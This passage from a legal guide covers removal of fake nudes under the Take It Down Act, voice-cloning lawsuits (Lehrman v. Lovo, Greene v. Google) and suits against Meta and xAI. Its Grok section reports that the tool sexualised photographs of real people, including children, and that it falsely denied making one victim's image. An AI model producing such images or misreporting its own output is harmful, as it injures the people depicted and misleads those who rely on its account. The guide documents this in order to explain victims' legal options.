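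A penalty for knowingly false requests would deter some of the abuse without much burden on real victims. A counter-notice is a harder choice because it would help the adult performer but could also help an abuser. Under copyright law's version, the person who posted the image receives the complaint, which would give an abusive ex-partner written proof that he had upset his target. Congress could let the poster object without seeing the complainant's details, and require the image to stay down while someone reviews the dispute.

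### One request, hour by hour

Suppose a nurse learns on a Friday evening that someone has posted a fake nude of her on a discussion site. The image uses her portrait from the hospital's staff page.

- Friday, 9:00 p.m. A friend sends her the link. She saves the evidence as described earlier, including the address of the post.
- 9:20 p.m. She looks for the site's removal form. The Act requires a clear and conspicuous notice, and the FTC suggests checking the menu on the post itself and the site's support pages. She has no account there and shouldn't need one.
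- 9:40 p.m. She submits the form with her typed signature, the link, her email address and two sentences: "This is a fake sexual image of me. I did not consent to anyone publishing it." She notes the report number. The FTC suggests that platforms issue these, but if the site doesn't, a screenshot of the confirmation page will do. The site now has until 9:40 p.m. on Sunday.
- 10:00 p.m. She hashes the image through StopNCII, so that its member platforms can look for copies. Those platforms may not include this site.
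- Saturday, 9:00 a.m. She reports the unknown poster to the local police and to the FBI at tips.fbi.gov. She doesn't have to wait for the 48 hours to end, because reporting a crime and requesting removal are separate.
- Saturday, 11:00 a.m. The site emails to ask for a photograph of her passport. She can reply that the Act doesn't list one among the required items, and point to the staff page, where the same portrait appears under her name. If the site had asked for a working link because hers was broken, she should send it immediately, since a request that doesn't let the site find the image isn't valid and the 48 hours may not have started.
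- Sunday, 3:00 p.m. The post disappears, along with two identical reposts. A cropped version on another account stays up. She files a second request for it, with its own 48 hours, and mentions the first report number.
- Tuesday, 3:00 p.m. The cropped version is still there. She takes a new screenshot that shows the time and goes to TakeItDown.ftc.gov. The form asks which platform she is reporting, where the image is, and what happened when she asked for its removal. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform. She can give as much or as little about herself as she likes, the FTC explains in a video, and can download a copy at the end.

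If the site had lacked a working removal form, she could have complained on Friday night. According to the FTC, a parent can report for a child, and anyone else can report with the victim's permission.

The FTC can't delete the image, and the Act sets no deadline for the agency to answer her. The agency uses complaints to investigate platforms, so hers may matter most alongside others about the same site. In the meantime, she can report the cropped image again and send the link to the police, who may be able to find out who posted it.

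## Cloned voices: Lehrman v. Lovo and Greene v. Google

Since the Take It Down Act doesn't cover cloned voices, a person whose clone reads advertisements or narrates podcasts usually has to sue under state law. The case then depends heavily on showing where the clone came from. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, the company acknowledged that it had made clones from two actors' recordings, so the main dispute was whether doing so broke any law. In *Greene v. Google*, Google says the voice belongs to someone else.

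### Two jobs on Fiverr

In October 2019 someone using the name "tomlsg" contacted Linnea Sage, a voice actor in New York, through Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell their services. When Sage asked what the recordings were for, he said they were test scripts for radio advertisements and that nobody outside his company would hear them. She recorded them for $400. In May 2020 another anonymous customer hired Paul Lehrman, also a New York voice actor, to make recordings for research. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the customer would use the recordings for nothing else, got one, and delivered them for $1,200.

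Both customers allegedly worked for Lovo, which sells software that reads text aloud in a choice of AI voices. Lovo's lawyers later identified Lehrman's customer as an employee, and the actors allege that Sage's customer was a founder.

On 11 July 2023 the two actors listened to a podcast with an AI narrator that sounded exactly like Lehrman. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had worked on the podcast, confirmed that the narration was made with a paid Lovo subscription. The actors then found the voice on Lovo's website under the name "Kyle Snow", along with a clone of Sage called "Sally Coleman". Lovo had also played one of Sage's real recordings alongside the clone in an investor pitch, which it had put on YouTube.

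The actors' lawyer sent a cease-and-desist letter that August. Lovo replied that it had created both characters from the Fiverr recordings, that it had permission, that sales were negligible and that it had taken the voices down. The actors say the voices stayed available. In May 2024 they sued in federal court for themselves and a proposed class of other voice actors and Lovo customers. Two months later Lovo argued that they had not plausibly claimed that the voices were theirs and not computer-generated, according to Law360's *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc*. Lovo's earlier reply, however, had said that it created the voices from the Fiverr recordings.

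Judge Oetken (2025) decided in July which claims in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* could go ahead. Because he was ruling on a motion to dismiss, he assumed the actors' account was true and asked only whether it plausibly amounted to a legal wrong.

### Why the trademark and most of the copyright claims failed

The actors argued that the clones would make people think they had a business connection with Lovo. Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, they had to identify a distinctive "mark" and show that confusion was likely. Oetken accepted that a voice can be a mark and that its owner need not be a celebrity. But a mark identifies where a product comes from, and the actors' voices were the product itself. He compared their claim to one brought by Babe Ruth's daughters over photographs of Ruth in a baseball calendar. The daughters lost because the photographs showed buyers what was in the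 calendar rather than who had made it.

Oetken also considered a new actor whose natural voice resembled Lehrman's. Because the Lanham Act does not require intent, the actors' theory would let Lehrman sue the newcomer just for working.

Their false advertising claim also failed. Lovo openly sold the voices as clones, so the invented names did not deceive anyone about what the voices were. Its promise that customers would receive all commercial rights may have been false, but this part of the Lanham Act covers only false claims about the nature, characteristics, qualities or geographic origin of a product or service.

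The actors made four copyright arguments:

- Lovo copied Sage's actual recording into its investor pitch. This claim survived. Fiverr's standard terms don't let buyers use a voice-over to promote a product unless they pay extra, and Lovo conceded that it had not.
- Lovo copied both actors' recordings to train its software. Oetken dismissed this because the complaint didn't explain, even roughly, what training is. He let them try again.
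- The clones' output infringed their copyright. This failed for good. Copyright in a sound recording covers the sounds in that recording, and Congress expressly allowed new recordings that imitate them, however closely.
- Lovo's customers infringed their copyright by using the clones, and Lovo was responsible. This failed along with the claim about output.

The third point matters most to people outside the entertainment business. A person can own the copyright in a voicemail and still have no copyright claim against someone who uses it to make a clone say different words. Copying the voicemail to build the clone might infringe, but Oetken left that training question open. Even the claim about Sage's recording wasn't certain to win. 43(B)log's *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* notes that courts often allow copying for comparative advertising, and a company that claims to match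 a human voice has few other ways to show that it does.

Oetken also dismissed the fraud claim. New York limits fraud damages to what the victim actually lost in the transaction, and the actors had received the agreed fees. Their real complaint, that Lovo had broken its promises, was a contract claim.

### The claims that survived

The contract claim went ahead because the actors had asked about use before they delivered anything. New York requires a signed written record for contracts that nobody can complete within a year, and a contract that limits use permanently falls under that rule. Lovo objected that the chat messages didn't identify it, but Oetken answered that a screen name can serve as a signature if the person typing meant to be bound. Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami explain in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* that he cared more about the substance of the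 agreement than about formal signatures. A voice actor who asks in a chat how a recording will be used before sending it may be creating important evidence for a later claim.

The consumer-protection claim rested on what Lovo told its customers. New York's laws against deceptive business practices and false advertising, unlike the Lanham Act, are not limited to claims about a product's nature or origin. Lovo promised subscribers full commercial rights, but a subscriber who used the "Kyle Snow" voice in an advertisement could be liable to Lehrman. The actors could sue as Lovo's competitors because the promise allegedly drew away customers who would otherwise have hired them.

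The most important claim for other victims came under sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law. Section 50 forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, and section 51 lets that person sue. Lovo argued that because New York passed a law on digital replicas of dead people in 2021, living people must have no protection against them. Oetken disagreed. He reasoned that New York's highest court had already held in 2018, in the actress Lindsay Lohan's lawsuit over a video game, that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait, so lawmakers had no need to repeat this for the living. He saw no reason to treat voices differently, and it didn't matter that Lovo had renamed the voices Kyle and Sally.

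The filing deadline was a bigger problem for the actors. A section 51 claim must be filed within one year of first publication, even if the victim discovers the use later. Lovo had published the clones well over a year before the suit, but republication starts a new one-year period. Oetken thought this exception could apply because the software kept producing new recordings in the actors' voices. Someone who finds a single old advertisement with a cloned voice may not have that argument, so they should see a lawyer quickly.

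### What was left to prove

Surviving a motion to dismiss proves nothing. At trial the actors would have had to show by a preponderance of the evidence what Oetken had only assumed. For the section 51 claim, the gap looked like this:

| Issue | What the actors alleged | What a trial would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The clones are recognisably their voices | Colleagues recognised them, and Lovo boasted that its clones were "practically indistinguishable" from the real voices | Whether jurors believe the colleagues after hearing the recordings |
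| Use in New York | Lovo had many customers there and advertised online | Sales and advertising records |
| Advertising or trade | Lovo used the voices in tutorials, promotional articles and the investor pitch | How Lovo used each voice, and whether selling the clone itself counts |
| No written consent | The Fiverr messages limited the use | Whether Fiverr's terms gave Lovo broader permission |
| Timing | Lovo's software kept making new recordings | Whether Lovo can show that the claim came too late |

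The issue in the third row could determine how much money is at stake. Oetken treated the advertising and tutorials as enough for the claim to proceed. 43(B)log interprets the New York cases to mean that selling the clone can't itself be "trade", and questions how much of the actors' loss came from the advertisements. If that interpretation is right, the law covers the demonstration video but not the thousands of recordings that customers made, which probably did more to replace the actors' work. I find that hard to reconcile with a statute that mentions trade as well as advertising, but New York courts have often read it narrowly.

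The parties would also have disputed damages. The actors estimated that customers might have used Lehrman's clone in hundreds of thousands of projects, while Lovo said hardly anyone had bought it. Both sides should have been able to resolve this from Lovo's usage logs.

### Lovo goes bankrupt

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025 that described the AI training in more detail, and Lovo again asked Oetken to dismiss the training claim, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits. He scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026, but on 27 May Lovo filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells a company's assets and pays its creditors. The filing automatically stopped the lawsuit.

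The stay, described in Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026), bars anyone from continuing a suit against the company over events before the bankruptcy, enforcing a judgment against it or taking control of its property. The clones may well count as property, so the actors probably can't force the company to delete them without going to the bankruptcy court. They can file a claim there or ask the bankruptcy judge to let the original suit continue.

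Neither route offers much. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). If those figures are right, about $227,000 would be left after the listed debts, or about $227 each if the class had 1,000 voice actors, before trustee and legal fees. The liabilities figure almost certainly doesn't include the full value of the actors' claims.

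The most detailed American ruling on voice clones may never lead to a verdict. Other courts can follow Oetken's reasoning, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind them.

*Vacker v. ElevenLabs* also ended without a verdict, because the parties settled. The audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett sued the voice company ElevenLabs in federal court in Delaware in 2024, alleging that it had made two of its stock voices from their published audiobooks. Unlike Lehrman and Sage, they had no contract or chat messages with the company to rely on. The settlement may have been better for them than winning a judgment against a company like Lovo, but it left undecided whether the voices were theirs and gives the next plaintiff no ruling to cite.

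### Midler, Waits and the sound-alike rule

Long before AI, advertisers who couldn't get a famous singer sometimes hired an imitator. In the 1980s the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler for a Ford commercial, but her agent refused. The agency got permission to use "Do You Want to Dance", a song Midler had recorded, then hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. People who heard the commercial told Midler they thought it was her.

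In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Midler could sue under California's judge-made law. The court limited its rule to cases where a defendant deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000 against the advertising agency.

Tom Waits, a singer with a famously gravelly voice who refused to do commercials, won a larger sum. Frito-Lay and its advertising agency had used an imitator in a radio advertisement for Doritos, even though a lawyer had warned the agency of the risk. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld $375,000 in compensation, $2 million in punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Of the $375,000, $100,000 was for the fee he could have charged, and the rest was for his distress and the damage to his reputation. The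 court struck out a separate $100,000 award under the Lanham Act because it compensated him twice for the same loss.

The jury in that case had to decide whether people who knew Waits's voice would believe he was singing, not just be reminded of him. A voice was "widely known" if a large number of people across a fairly large area knew it.

These rules protect unknown speakers poorly. If a company hires an actor to imitate a retired teacher whose storytelling recordings have a few hundred fans, the sound-alike rule doesn't protect her, even if her voice is as distinctive as Midler's, because it isn't widely known. She would have a stronger claim if the company had cloned her recordings, because neither sections 50 and 51 nor California's publicity statute requires fame. She would still have to show that the clone is of her. Unlike Midler, who could call strangers who recognised her at once,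 she would have to rely on family and friends, whom a defendant would call biased.

California's statute covers a person's "voice", but the *Midler* judges held that it didn't apply to Midler because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's. It remains an open question whether an AI clone is the original person's voice under that statute or only an imitation of it. Oetken ruled that a clone can count as the person's voice under New York law, and Tennessee's law explicitly covers simulated voices.

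### Greene v. Google

David Greene hosted the NPR radio programme *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade. In September 2024 Google added a feature to NotebookLM, its research assistant, that turns a user's documents into a conversation between two AI podcast hosts, one male and one female. According to TheWrap, friends then began asking Greene whether he had licensed his voice to the company. He told the *Washington Post* that he was "completely freaked out".

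Greene sued Google in a California state court on 23 January 2026. His lawyers, Mao and Stein (2026), allege in *Greene v. Google* that the company trained NotebookLM's male host on his voice or otherwise set out to imitate him. They rely on California's publicity statute and the judge-made right of publicity, and also claim unfair competition and unjust enrichment. Google has called the allegations "baseless" and says it paid a professional actor, according to Neowin's *NPR host David Greene sues Google over NotebookLM voice*.

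Google then filed a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss, arguing that the complaint was legally insufficient. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported at the end of October that the judge had overruled the demurrer. The case therefore continues, with the question of whose voice it is still undecided.

Greene has better evidence of recognition than most people could get. In October 2024, more than a year before the suit, a writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, remarked that the host sounded "eerily like" him. A spontaneous comment like that is stronger evidence than the opinion of a listener who knows about the lawsuit. Another review in the complaint is weaker evidence because its writer only compared the podcast to a "typical NPR explainer", which fits a company that wanted a public-radio style just as well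 as one that copied a particular host.

What Greene has to prove depends on how Google made the voice:

| If Google... | California's statute | The *Midler* rule |
|---|---|---|
| built the voice from Greene's recordings | Probably applies, if a clone counts as his "voice" | Applies if his voice is distinctive and widely known |
| hired an actor and told him to sound like Greene | Probably doesn't apply, because the voice is the actor's | Applies on the same conditions |
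| hired an actor who happens to sound like Greene | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply, because nobody imitated him deliberately |

The *Midler* rule refers to professional singers, so Greene, a broadcaster, also needs the court to extend it. That seems a small step for someone with millions of listeners. The statute also requires that the defendant used the voice "knowingly". Weintraub Tobin's *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (2026) identifies this requirement and Google's training data as the keys to the case.

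Greene wants the court to award him his losses and Google's profits, and to make Google delete data derived from him and stop offering products that rely on it. He also wants statutory damages for every podcast in his voice. At the statute's $750 each, a million podcasts would come to $750 million. But in *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a California appeals court allowed only one $750 award to a man whose name a company had put on about 14,000 certificates, so Greene's actual losses and Google's profits probably matter much more than statutory damages.

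### What the forensic comparison measured

Greene hired a company that searches the internet for deepfakes. It compared his broadcasts with the NotebookLM host and reported 53–60% confidence that Google had trained the voice on him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company considers this score "relatively high" for a comparison of a real voice with an artificial one, but noted that the suit alleges the training without proving it.

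The percentages are the similarity scores from four speaker-recognition models (0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61), expressed on a scale from -100% to 100%. Like a detector's score, they aren't probabilities.

Such a model splits a recording into very short slices and measures how much energy each has at different pitches. This energy pattern depends partly on the size and shape of the speaker's throat and mouth. A neural network turns the measurements into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network on recordings of thousands of people, so that two recordings of the same person produce similar lists and recordings of different people produce dissimilar ones. To check whether two recordings are of the same person, the software compares their lists.

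A very simple model might describe each voice with only two numbers, such as (3, 4) for one recording and (5, 0) for another. To compare them, software multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15. It then treats each pair as an arrow on a graph and divides by the length of both arrows. Each is 5 units long, so the score is 15 / (5 × 5) = 0.6. The score would be 1 if the arrows pointed the same way and 0 if they were at right angles.

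To interpret a score of 0.6, an examiner needs to know how often the model gives that score to recordings of the same person and of different people. Suppose she tests 1,000 pairs of recordings of the same man and 150 score about 0.6, then tests 1,000 pairs of recordings of two different men and only 5 do. The score is therefore 150 / 5 = 30 times as likely if the recordings come from one man. This figure is called the likelihood ratio. If the two possibilities were equally likely based on the other evidence, the odds that the recordings come from one man are now 30 to 1, or a probability of about 97%.

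But Google claims that the host is an actor who resembles Greene, not a man chosen at random. The fair test would therefore use pairs of different men whom listeners find hard to tell apart. If 75 of 1,000 such pairs scored about 0.6, the likelihood ratio would be only 150 / 75 = 2. Starting from equal odds, the probability that the voice is Greene's would be about 67%. The strength of a score as evidence therefore depends on which men the examiner uses for comparison.

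As controls, the firm compared the AI host with other NPR hosts to check whether any public-radio voice would match, and most scored far lower than Greene. The highest was A Martínez, at 0.35 in one recording. Martínez and Greene, two different people, scored 0.34 against each other. The AI host is therefore closer to Greene than Martínez is, but the firm tested far too few hosts to show how often the voices of two different people score 0.6. The results contain no likelihood ratio. The four models also analyzed the same voices, and developers often train such models on similar data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent models would be.

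There is also a selection effect, because listeners could compare the AI host with every broadcaster they knew and naturally thought of one who sounded similar. If 5 in 1,000 unrelated men score about 0.6, around 10 of 2,000 well-known male broadcasters would do so by coincidence, and any of them might honestly believe that Google had copied him.

Greene may still be right. On some voice-comparison models, two different people may almost never score as high as 0.6, in which case the firm's "53–60%" makes his evidence look weaker than it is. But even a perfect comparison would show only that two voices are alike. It could not distinguish a clone from a gifted impersonator, or show which recordings Google used. The firm's chief executive went well beyond the scores when he gave a "confident opinion" that Google's model was trained on Greene's voice.

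Voice comparison has a poor history in California courts. The state's leading decision on new scientific evidence, *People v. Kelly* (1976), concerned "voiceprints", charts of the sound frequencies in a person's speech. The California Supreme Court reversed an extortion conviction because the prosecution's only expert, a police officer who had built his career on the technique, could not show that scientists generally accepted it. Modern software is much better, but Greene will need both a surprising match and an expert who can explain the method and its error rates in person.

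### What Google's records could settle

Greene couldn't see how Google made the voice when he filed the suit. In discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other, he can ask for:

- the actor's contract and invoices, and the original studio recordings
- the casting brief, and any messages about what the host should sound like
- the list of recordings that engineers used to create this particular voice, and the dates on which they added them
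- the wider collection of audio that Google used to train the underlying speech model

The studio recordings would be the most useful because an examiner could use the same models to compare both the actor and Greene with the AI host. If the actor scored 0.85 against the host and Greene scored 0.60, the simplest explanation would be that Google is telling the truth about where the voice came from. If the actor scored only 0.40, Google would need to explain the low score.

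The casting brief matters even if the actor exists. A request for "someone like David Greene" would support the *Midler* claim, as the agency's instructions to the backing singer did. Asking for a warm, conversational public-radio voice would not, because Greene doesn't own that style.

The wider training collection is the item most likely to mislead. Greene worked in radio for years, so a large collection of speech could easily contain some of his broadcasts. Suppose Google's engineers trained a model on 100,000 speakers, including Greene, and then gave it the actor's voice. His recordings would have helped the model learn what speech sounds like, but the host would not be a clone of him. Greene would need evidence tying his recordings to this voice, such as a folder of *Morning Edition* clips that engineers used when they created the host. Google could retrain the system without his recordings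 and show that the voice comes out the same, though this would be expensive and Greene's expert would want to check the work.

Google will probably say that much of this is confidential. Judges usually respond by letting only the lawyers and outside experts see the material. Greene keeps the burden of persuasion even if the records are incomplete, which could be harsh on someone whose opponent controls nearly all the evidence.

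Lehrman and Sage could show where their clones came from without a similarity score because they had Lovo's letter, two sets of chat messages and the names of the files they had sold. Most people whose voices are cloned from podcasts, voicemails or social media posts will be closer to Greene's position. Someone who suspects a clone can start as the actors did, by asking whoever published the recording which software and voice they used.

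## Suing platforms and tool makers: Forrest v. Meta and the Grok cases

David Greene knew which company to sue, but many victims have only a username, and the person behind it may be a teenager or someone with no savings. A platform or AI company has an address, can usually pay a judgment, and can change its software to prevent the same thing from happening to others. However, companies have defences that the poster lacks, especially Section 230, and their terms of service may send the case to a court far from the victim's home.

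### Finding an anonymous poster

An American court will let a victim sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and use subpoenas to find out who he is. It usually goes like this:

1. She files the suit and asks the judge to allow an early subpoena. The parties normally start exchanging evidence only after they have met to plan the case, which can't happen while one of them is unknown.
2. She subpoenas the platform for the account's records, such as an email address, a phone number and the IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) that the user logged in from. Federal privacy law generally stops the platform from giving her his private messages.
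3. She looks up which internet provider controls the IP address and subpoenas it for the name of the customer. The provider usually warns the customer, who can ask the judge to block the subpoena.
4. The provider gives her the name on the bill. If five students share the flat, she still has to show which of them posted the image.

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so many courts want to see that a plaintiff's claim has substance before they unmask a poster. Under *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), an influential New Jersey decision, the plaintiff must try to notify the poster, identify the exact post and offer evidence for each element of her claim. The judge then weighs her need for the name against the poster's interest in staying anonymous. A victim of a fake nude can often provide the evidence with a sworn statement that she never posed for the image or agreed to its publication,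 but a mayor who objects to a satirical clip will find it harder.

A victim who took the original photograph herself probably owns the copyright, so under copyright law she may be able to get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an alleged infringer without filing a lawsuit first.

The search for an anonymous poster can fail at any step. An American subpoena has little force against a foreign service with no US office, and a request through that country's courts can take many months. The poster may have hidden his IP address behind a VPN that keeps no logs. The platform or internet provider may already have deleted its records. The deadline for suing may also pass during the search, and most federal courts won't let a plaintiff replace "John Doe" with a real name after the deadline just because she didn't know it. New York's one-year limit on section 51 claims leaves little time for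 two rounds of subpoenas.

The AI company's records may identify the maker faster, but victims depend on the company to share them. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes a Wyoming plaintiff who alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at age 11. She says xAI reported the matter to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children but sent only the original photograph. She also says xAI didn't respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP data that could have identified her stepfather quickly.

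### Forrest v. Meta

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, learned in 2019 that advertisements on Facebook were using his name and likeness to promote cryptocurrency and other fraudulent investments. He complained to Facebook several times and wrote an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg. In 2021 he sued in a California state court, which dismissed his complaint the next year, mainly because of Section 230. He amended the complaint, and Meta moved the case to federal court in the Northern District of California, where Meta has been much less successful.

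Forrest argues that Meta helped to make the scam advertisements. He says the scammers supplied the basic material and Meta's Ads Manager software determined what the finished advertisements looked like. Its tools could mix and match images, video, text and sound, and use generative AI to favour versions that people were more likely to respond to. If he is right, Meta can't say that all the content came from somebody else.

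In June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts let the negligence and publicity claims go ahead, largely because Section 230 is an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove. On a motion to dismiss, Meta could not introduce its own facts, so it could win only if Forrest's allegations put the defence beyond dispute. Pitts found a factual dispute about whether Meta's tools were neutral or contributed to what made the advertisements unlawful. For the publicity claim, it was enough at this stage that Forrest alleged Meta earned more from advertisements with his face than it would have without it.

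Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks the judge was too generous to Forrest. In his blog post *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, he points out that Forrest had not clearly alleged how the tools worked, and that Google won a similar case 15 years earlier even though it had made suggestions to scam advertisers. If vague allegations are enough, almost anyone in a fake advertisement can put Meta through years of expensive litigation. But a judge who demanded that detail at the start would be asking the plaintiff for evidence that only Meta has.

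### The missing records

It then emerged that Meta had not kept complete records of which version of each advertisement people saw. The court needs this evidence to decide whether Meta helped to make a particular advertisement. In August 2026 Pitts ruled that Meta should have been keeping the data since 2019, when Forrest's lawyers put it on notice, according to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026). Meta said it had needed two years to learn that the data existed in its own systems, which Pitts called "simply not credible".

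He ordered Meta to pay Forrest's legal fees and costs for the dispute, and imposed three remedies:

- Meta can't argue that Forrest failed to prove something that the lost data could have shown.
- Where complete delivery records are missing, the court will presume that every change Meta's software prepared for an advertisement appeared in a version that people saw.
- If the jurors find that Meta meant to deprive Forrest of the data, they may infer that it would have hurt Meta's case.

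Suppose a scammer uploaded a photograph of Forrest with the words "My new investment". Meta's records show that its software prepared a brighter photograph and a new caption, "Andrew Forrest guarantees your income", but not whether anyone saw either. Under the second remedy, Forrest could treat it as established that the new caption ran, instead of having to prove it. He would still have to address what made the advertisement unlawful. Brightening the photograph contributed nothing to the fraud, so Meta shouldn't lose its protection because of that change, but it probably should because of the invented guarantee.

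Pitts found gross negligence but not intent, according to B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026), so the third remedy may never apply. Meta was expected to ask Pitts by the end of 2026 to dismiss the case under Section 230. Forrest can afford a long case. He has had nine lawyers from three firms working on it and has said he doesn't care what it costs.

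The retired nurse in the earlier example can't litigate as Forrest did, but she might benefit from his case. Pitts reasoned that any reasonable social media company would know that its tools for altering content are central to a Section 230 defence. A letter that identifies the advertisement and asks Meta to keep its delivery and editing records would make it harder for the company to claim ignorance later.

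### Other suits over fake advertisements

A second judge in the same district reached a similar conclusion about Section 230 in March 2026. *Bouck v. Meta* concerned victims of a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters push up the price of a cheap share and then sell their own. One advertisement appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, a businessman from the television programme *Shark Tank*, promoting a private group that shared stock tips. The judge held that offering AI enhancements to deceptive advertisers could count as taking part in what made the advertisements illegal. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, describes the court as deciding this "relatively easily".

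*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, shows that getting past Section 230 didn't win the case. In June a California federal judge dismissed a proposed class action alleging that Meta's AI tools enabled investment schemes on Facebook. The judge ruled that federal securities law barred the state claims, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams*.

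Those suits came from people who lost money. Two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated also sued Meta, which invoked Section 230 against them too (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). At an August hearing, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. In California, a plaintiff whose face is recognisable in a fake advertisement therefore also has to tie Meta's own tools to the deception.

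In *Hepp v. Facebook*, the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, treated the right of publicity as intellectual property, which Section 230 doesn't cover. It also revived a publicity claim by Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, who sued Meta over advertisements that used his name and image to sell CBD, a cannabis extract. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, normally lets Section 230 block publicity claims over content from third parties.

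Huckabee still had to show that Meta was plausibly aware of facts that made the misuse apparent. Volokh writes in *Mike Huckabee's False-Advertising-Related Case Against Meta Can Go Forward* that three allegations together were enough: earlier fraudulent CBD advertisements on Facebook, the oddity of Huckabee endorsing CBD, and a link to a fake Fox News article. Goldman complains on his blog, in *Scammy Ad Lawsuits Keep Vexing the Courts*, that the court didn't explain how one bogus link shows awareness of the other advertisements. A victim who reports a fake should still describe the signs that it is fake, since the platform learns much less from a bare complaint that "this isn't me".

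A company that loses an early argument about Section 230 may also have to keep defending the case before it can appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's early appeal in litigation over social media addiction, saying that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Plaintiffs in the western states therefore have a better chance of seeing a company's records before an appeals court can end the case.

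### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

In the Grok cases, xAI's software generated the entire image. X users could tag the @grok account under someone's photograph and ask for an edited version, which Grok posted publicly. On 24 December 2025, xAI opened this feature to all X users. Within days, people were asking Grok to put women into bikinis, then transparent bikinis, then sexual poses.

Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed for a South Carolina woman, cites two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok produced. The *New York Times* conservatively estimated that 41% of the more than 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in 11 days. It found that about 65% of a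 random sample of 20,000 images were sexualised and applied that share to the total of about 4.6 million.

With a sample that large, chance alone would move the estimate by less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images. The definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate far more, and the group included people in swimwear. The figure also doesn't measure how many people objected. Baldocchi cites Copyleaks, an AI detection company, which believes the trend began with adult performers who asked Grok for sexual images of themselves. The number of people with a legal claim could therefore be much smaller than the estimated three million images.

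xAI restricted image editing on X to paying subscribers on 8 January. A week later it announced that Grok would stop putting real people into revealing clothing in some places. After xAI announced its limits, the Associated Press found that a free account in California could still make such images, Baldocchi notes.

### What the plaintiffs claim

Jane Doe, the South Carolina woman, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January 2026. The next morning she found that Grok had posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, with no label marking it as AI-made. X at first refused to remove it. She complained to Grok, which replied that it had not made the image and was sorry this was happening to her. Hendrix (2026) cautions in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* that such chatbot answers are unreliable. X took the image down on the third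 day, after more than 100 people had seen it. She lost about five hours of unpaid work.

She sued xAI on 23 January in the Northern District of California, on behalf of everyone in the same position. The Take It Down Act doesn't let victims sue, so her lawyers rely on older kinds of claim. There are 11 in all, including these:

- **Defective design.** Grok is a product, they say, and xAI sold it without safeguards that its competitors use. Those include filtering sexual material out of the training data, blocking certain prompts and checking each finished image before anyone sees it. They quote Grok's published instructions, which said that, unless told otherwise, it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content".
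- **Publicity.** xAI allegedly used people's likenesses to sell Grok. The lawyers compare the period before 8 January to a free trial, after which people had to pay for the same feature.
- **Public nuisance.** This claim is for conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right that the whole public shares. The lawyers say the public has a right to be free of such images, and ask for an order to abate the nuisance.
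- **Defamation.** The image falsely suggested that she had posed for it.

The publicity claim could produce the largest total, because California's $750 minimum would come to $75 million for a class of 100,000 people. But xAI can answer that it edited a picture at a user's request and never put Jane Doe in an advertisement. Her lawyers have to show that people subscribed because they could undress strangers in pictures, and xAI's sales and usage records would be the best evidence of that. The nuisance claim looks weaker, because courts usually reserve nuisance claims for harm to shared things like clean water or a clear road. A fake of one woman injures her own privacy, even if many other women suffer the same injury.

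By the summer the suit had four plaintiffs. One of the other three is a person from Ohio, and Grok allegedly posted at least six altered images of them. Another is a New Jersey man who had posted a shirtless photograph. The third is from South Carolina, and her father allegedly used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child.

Three Tennessee teenagers also sued xAI in California in March, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Another proposed class action, filed in August, accuses xAI of feeding such images back into Grok's training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

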